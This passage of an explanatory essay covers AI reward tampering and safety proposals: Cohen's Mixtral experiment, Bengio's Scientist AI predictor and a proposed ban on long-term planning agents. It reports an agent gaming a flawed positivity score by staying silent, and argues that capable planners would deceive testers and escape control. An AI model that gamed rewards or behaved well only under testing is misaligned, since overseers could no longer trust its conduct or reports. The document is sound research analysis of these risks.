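The 20-bit figure is invented, and a real reward-maximising program would be longer. But the limit doesn't depend on how decent the people were. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still encounter road conditions missing from their enormous datasets. The loophole comes from the same construction that protected the garden robot's owner, in which Model B predicted a change after an unprecedented event.

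Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral, an open language model. One copy of Mixtral played a student. The agent, built on another copy, played a teacher and received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Each conversation was 256 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the agent had a fixed KL budget for each one.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The agent also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, which made room for more replies and so more reward. With 10 nats, it stayed silent only part of the time. In both cases it used much of its budget on the first few turns, after which Mixtral also predicted continued silence.

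A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that Mixtral would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral's imitation of them. In comparisons judged by another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, the original Mixtral's teaching was rated better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't make the silences rarer, which suggests that developers should watch the total penalty rather than the penalty per word.

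The experiment supports only part of the theory. It does show that strange behaviour can incur only a small penalty when a learned predictor is used to set that penalty. But the agent's silence was a simple habit that happened to score well, not a general strategy for maximising reward, and the agent exploited a flawed score without controlling anybody.

Cohen and colleagues again propose pessimism as the remedy. A pessimistic predictor gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the trusted person gives it. If one such model gives threats zero probability, the agent receives an infinite penalty for making one. The predictor's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true model of the person is among the credible ones, staying close to this predictor keeps the agent at least as close to how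 she would act. Nobody yet knows how to compute the predictor efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it would hold back an AI whose value lay in doing things no human would do.

### A system that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build capable AI that has no reward to pursue. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* illustrates his reasons with a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. Once grown, the grizzly can take the fish from the trainer's hand and no longer needs the tricks. Bengio and his co-authors, who include Cohen, argue that a capable reward maximiser would be *right* to generalise in this way, for much the same reason that Cohen's agent settles on the camera hypothesis. Because they expect a maximiser that reasons well to tamper with its reward, they don't count on greater intelligence to prevent tampering.

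They propose a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a design with three parts:

- **Data that separates claims from facts.** A review calling a hotel quiet enters the data as a record that a certain guest wrote this on a certain date. Whether the hotel is quiet remains an open question for the system to estimate. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements enter as facts.
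- **Training that ignores consequences.** The Predictor learns to give the probabilities that its data and starting assumptions support. What happens after it gives an answer never affects its training.
- **A guardrail.** Before releasing an answer, a separate program asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the chance of harm. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but estimates a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm, so the program withholds the answer.

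LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, explains the training rule with the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to be right. A Predictor has no such incentive if its training never rewards it for the effects of its forecasts. Its training also doesn't reward it for pleasing a human rater, so the first two premises of Russell's argument are false for it. To keep them false, developers must not choose the next version based on results after release. If a company kept whichever Predictor earned the most thumbs-up ratings, it would again be selecting for human approval.

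Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to understate dangers in many answers in a coordinated way, and nothing in training rewards that coordination. If a disaster required 20 particular answers to be wrong, and each independently had a 50% chance of being wrong, the chance of all 20 being wrong would be about one in a million. However, errors in a neural network are rarely independent, because one faulty internal feature can distort many answers at once. The proof therefore depends on whether dangerous Predictors are as rare as they argue. It also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

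### From predictor to agent

One objection is that somebody could turn the Predictor into an agent. A short program could query it for the message that would earn the highest rating from a customer, send that message, and repeat. If the Predictor reported its predictions truthfully, it would sometimes name a false booking confirmation. The program and the Predictor together would then be a signal maximiser, even though the Predictor had no goals and its reports were truthful.

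LawZero's researchers accept much of this. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write that developers can easily give a predictive language model goals through further training or the software around it. The researchers propose restricting access to the system and blocking questions about how agents behave. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't rule out using the Predictor inside an agent. They propose keeping any goals in code that people can inspect, with the guardrail checking each action. This is an improvement on goals hidden in a network, but it doesn't protect anyone from an operator who removes the guardrail.

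LawZero is itself working on agents. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls agentic extensions "precisely the directions of current research" and says the safety case alone does not cover larger agents built on the Predictor.

The project started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and has since received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026 for training and testing the main components. The 2026 paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the proof's assumptions.

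### A ban on capable long-term planners

If nobody can make capable reward maximisers safe, governments could forbid them. Russell, Bengio and three co-authors propose this in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*. They argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, including agents that do not learn from reward. They would bar developers from building such agents if the agents would be "sufficiently capable", and have governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. According to an abstract of the article, they also want mandatory reporting.

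They propose a ban instead of a safety test because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. An agent that plans far enough ahead has a reason to behave well during testing. The rule would allow myopic systems and predictors, but it would probably prohibit sufficiently capable versions of the agents that Silver and Sutton want, which pursue goals over months or years.

The same reasoning makes the rule hard to apply. If tests cannot reveal the danger, regulators cannot easily use them to show that an agent exceeds the legal limit, and developers cannot use them to prove that an agent is harmless. The law would need another measure of capability, such as the computing power used in training, which is a poor guide to how far ahead a system plans. A ban in one country might also move the work to another. And if Turner is right that training rarely produces systems that seek reward,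 the rule would prohibit some useful agents that would never have tried to control anyone. Cohen and colleagues could reply that mistakenly allowing a dangerous agent might be irreversible.

Some laws passed since 2024 resemble the reporting part of the proposal. The European Union's AI Act began imposing duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Neither law prohibits long-term planning agents. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy, does not prohibit them either.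 It lists long-range autonomy as a subject for research but sets no level at which development must stop.

Companies have continued to release agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that society has not rejected autonomous agents that lack credible means of making them safe, contrary to an earlier prediction. Osogami's *Position* (2025) criticises rules that use computing power as a proxy for danger, and proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own. Such a rule could also cover an agent built around a harmless predictor.
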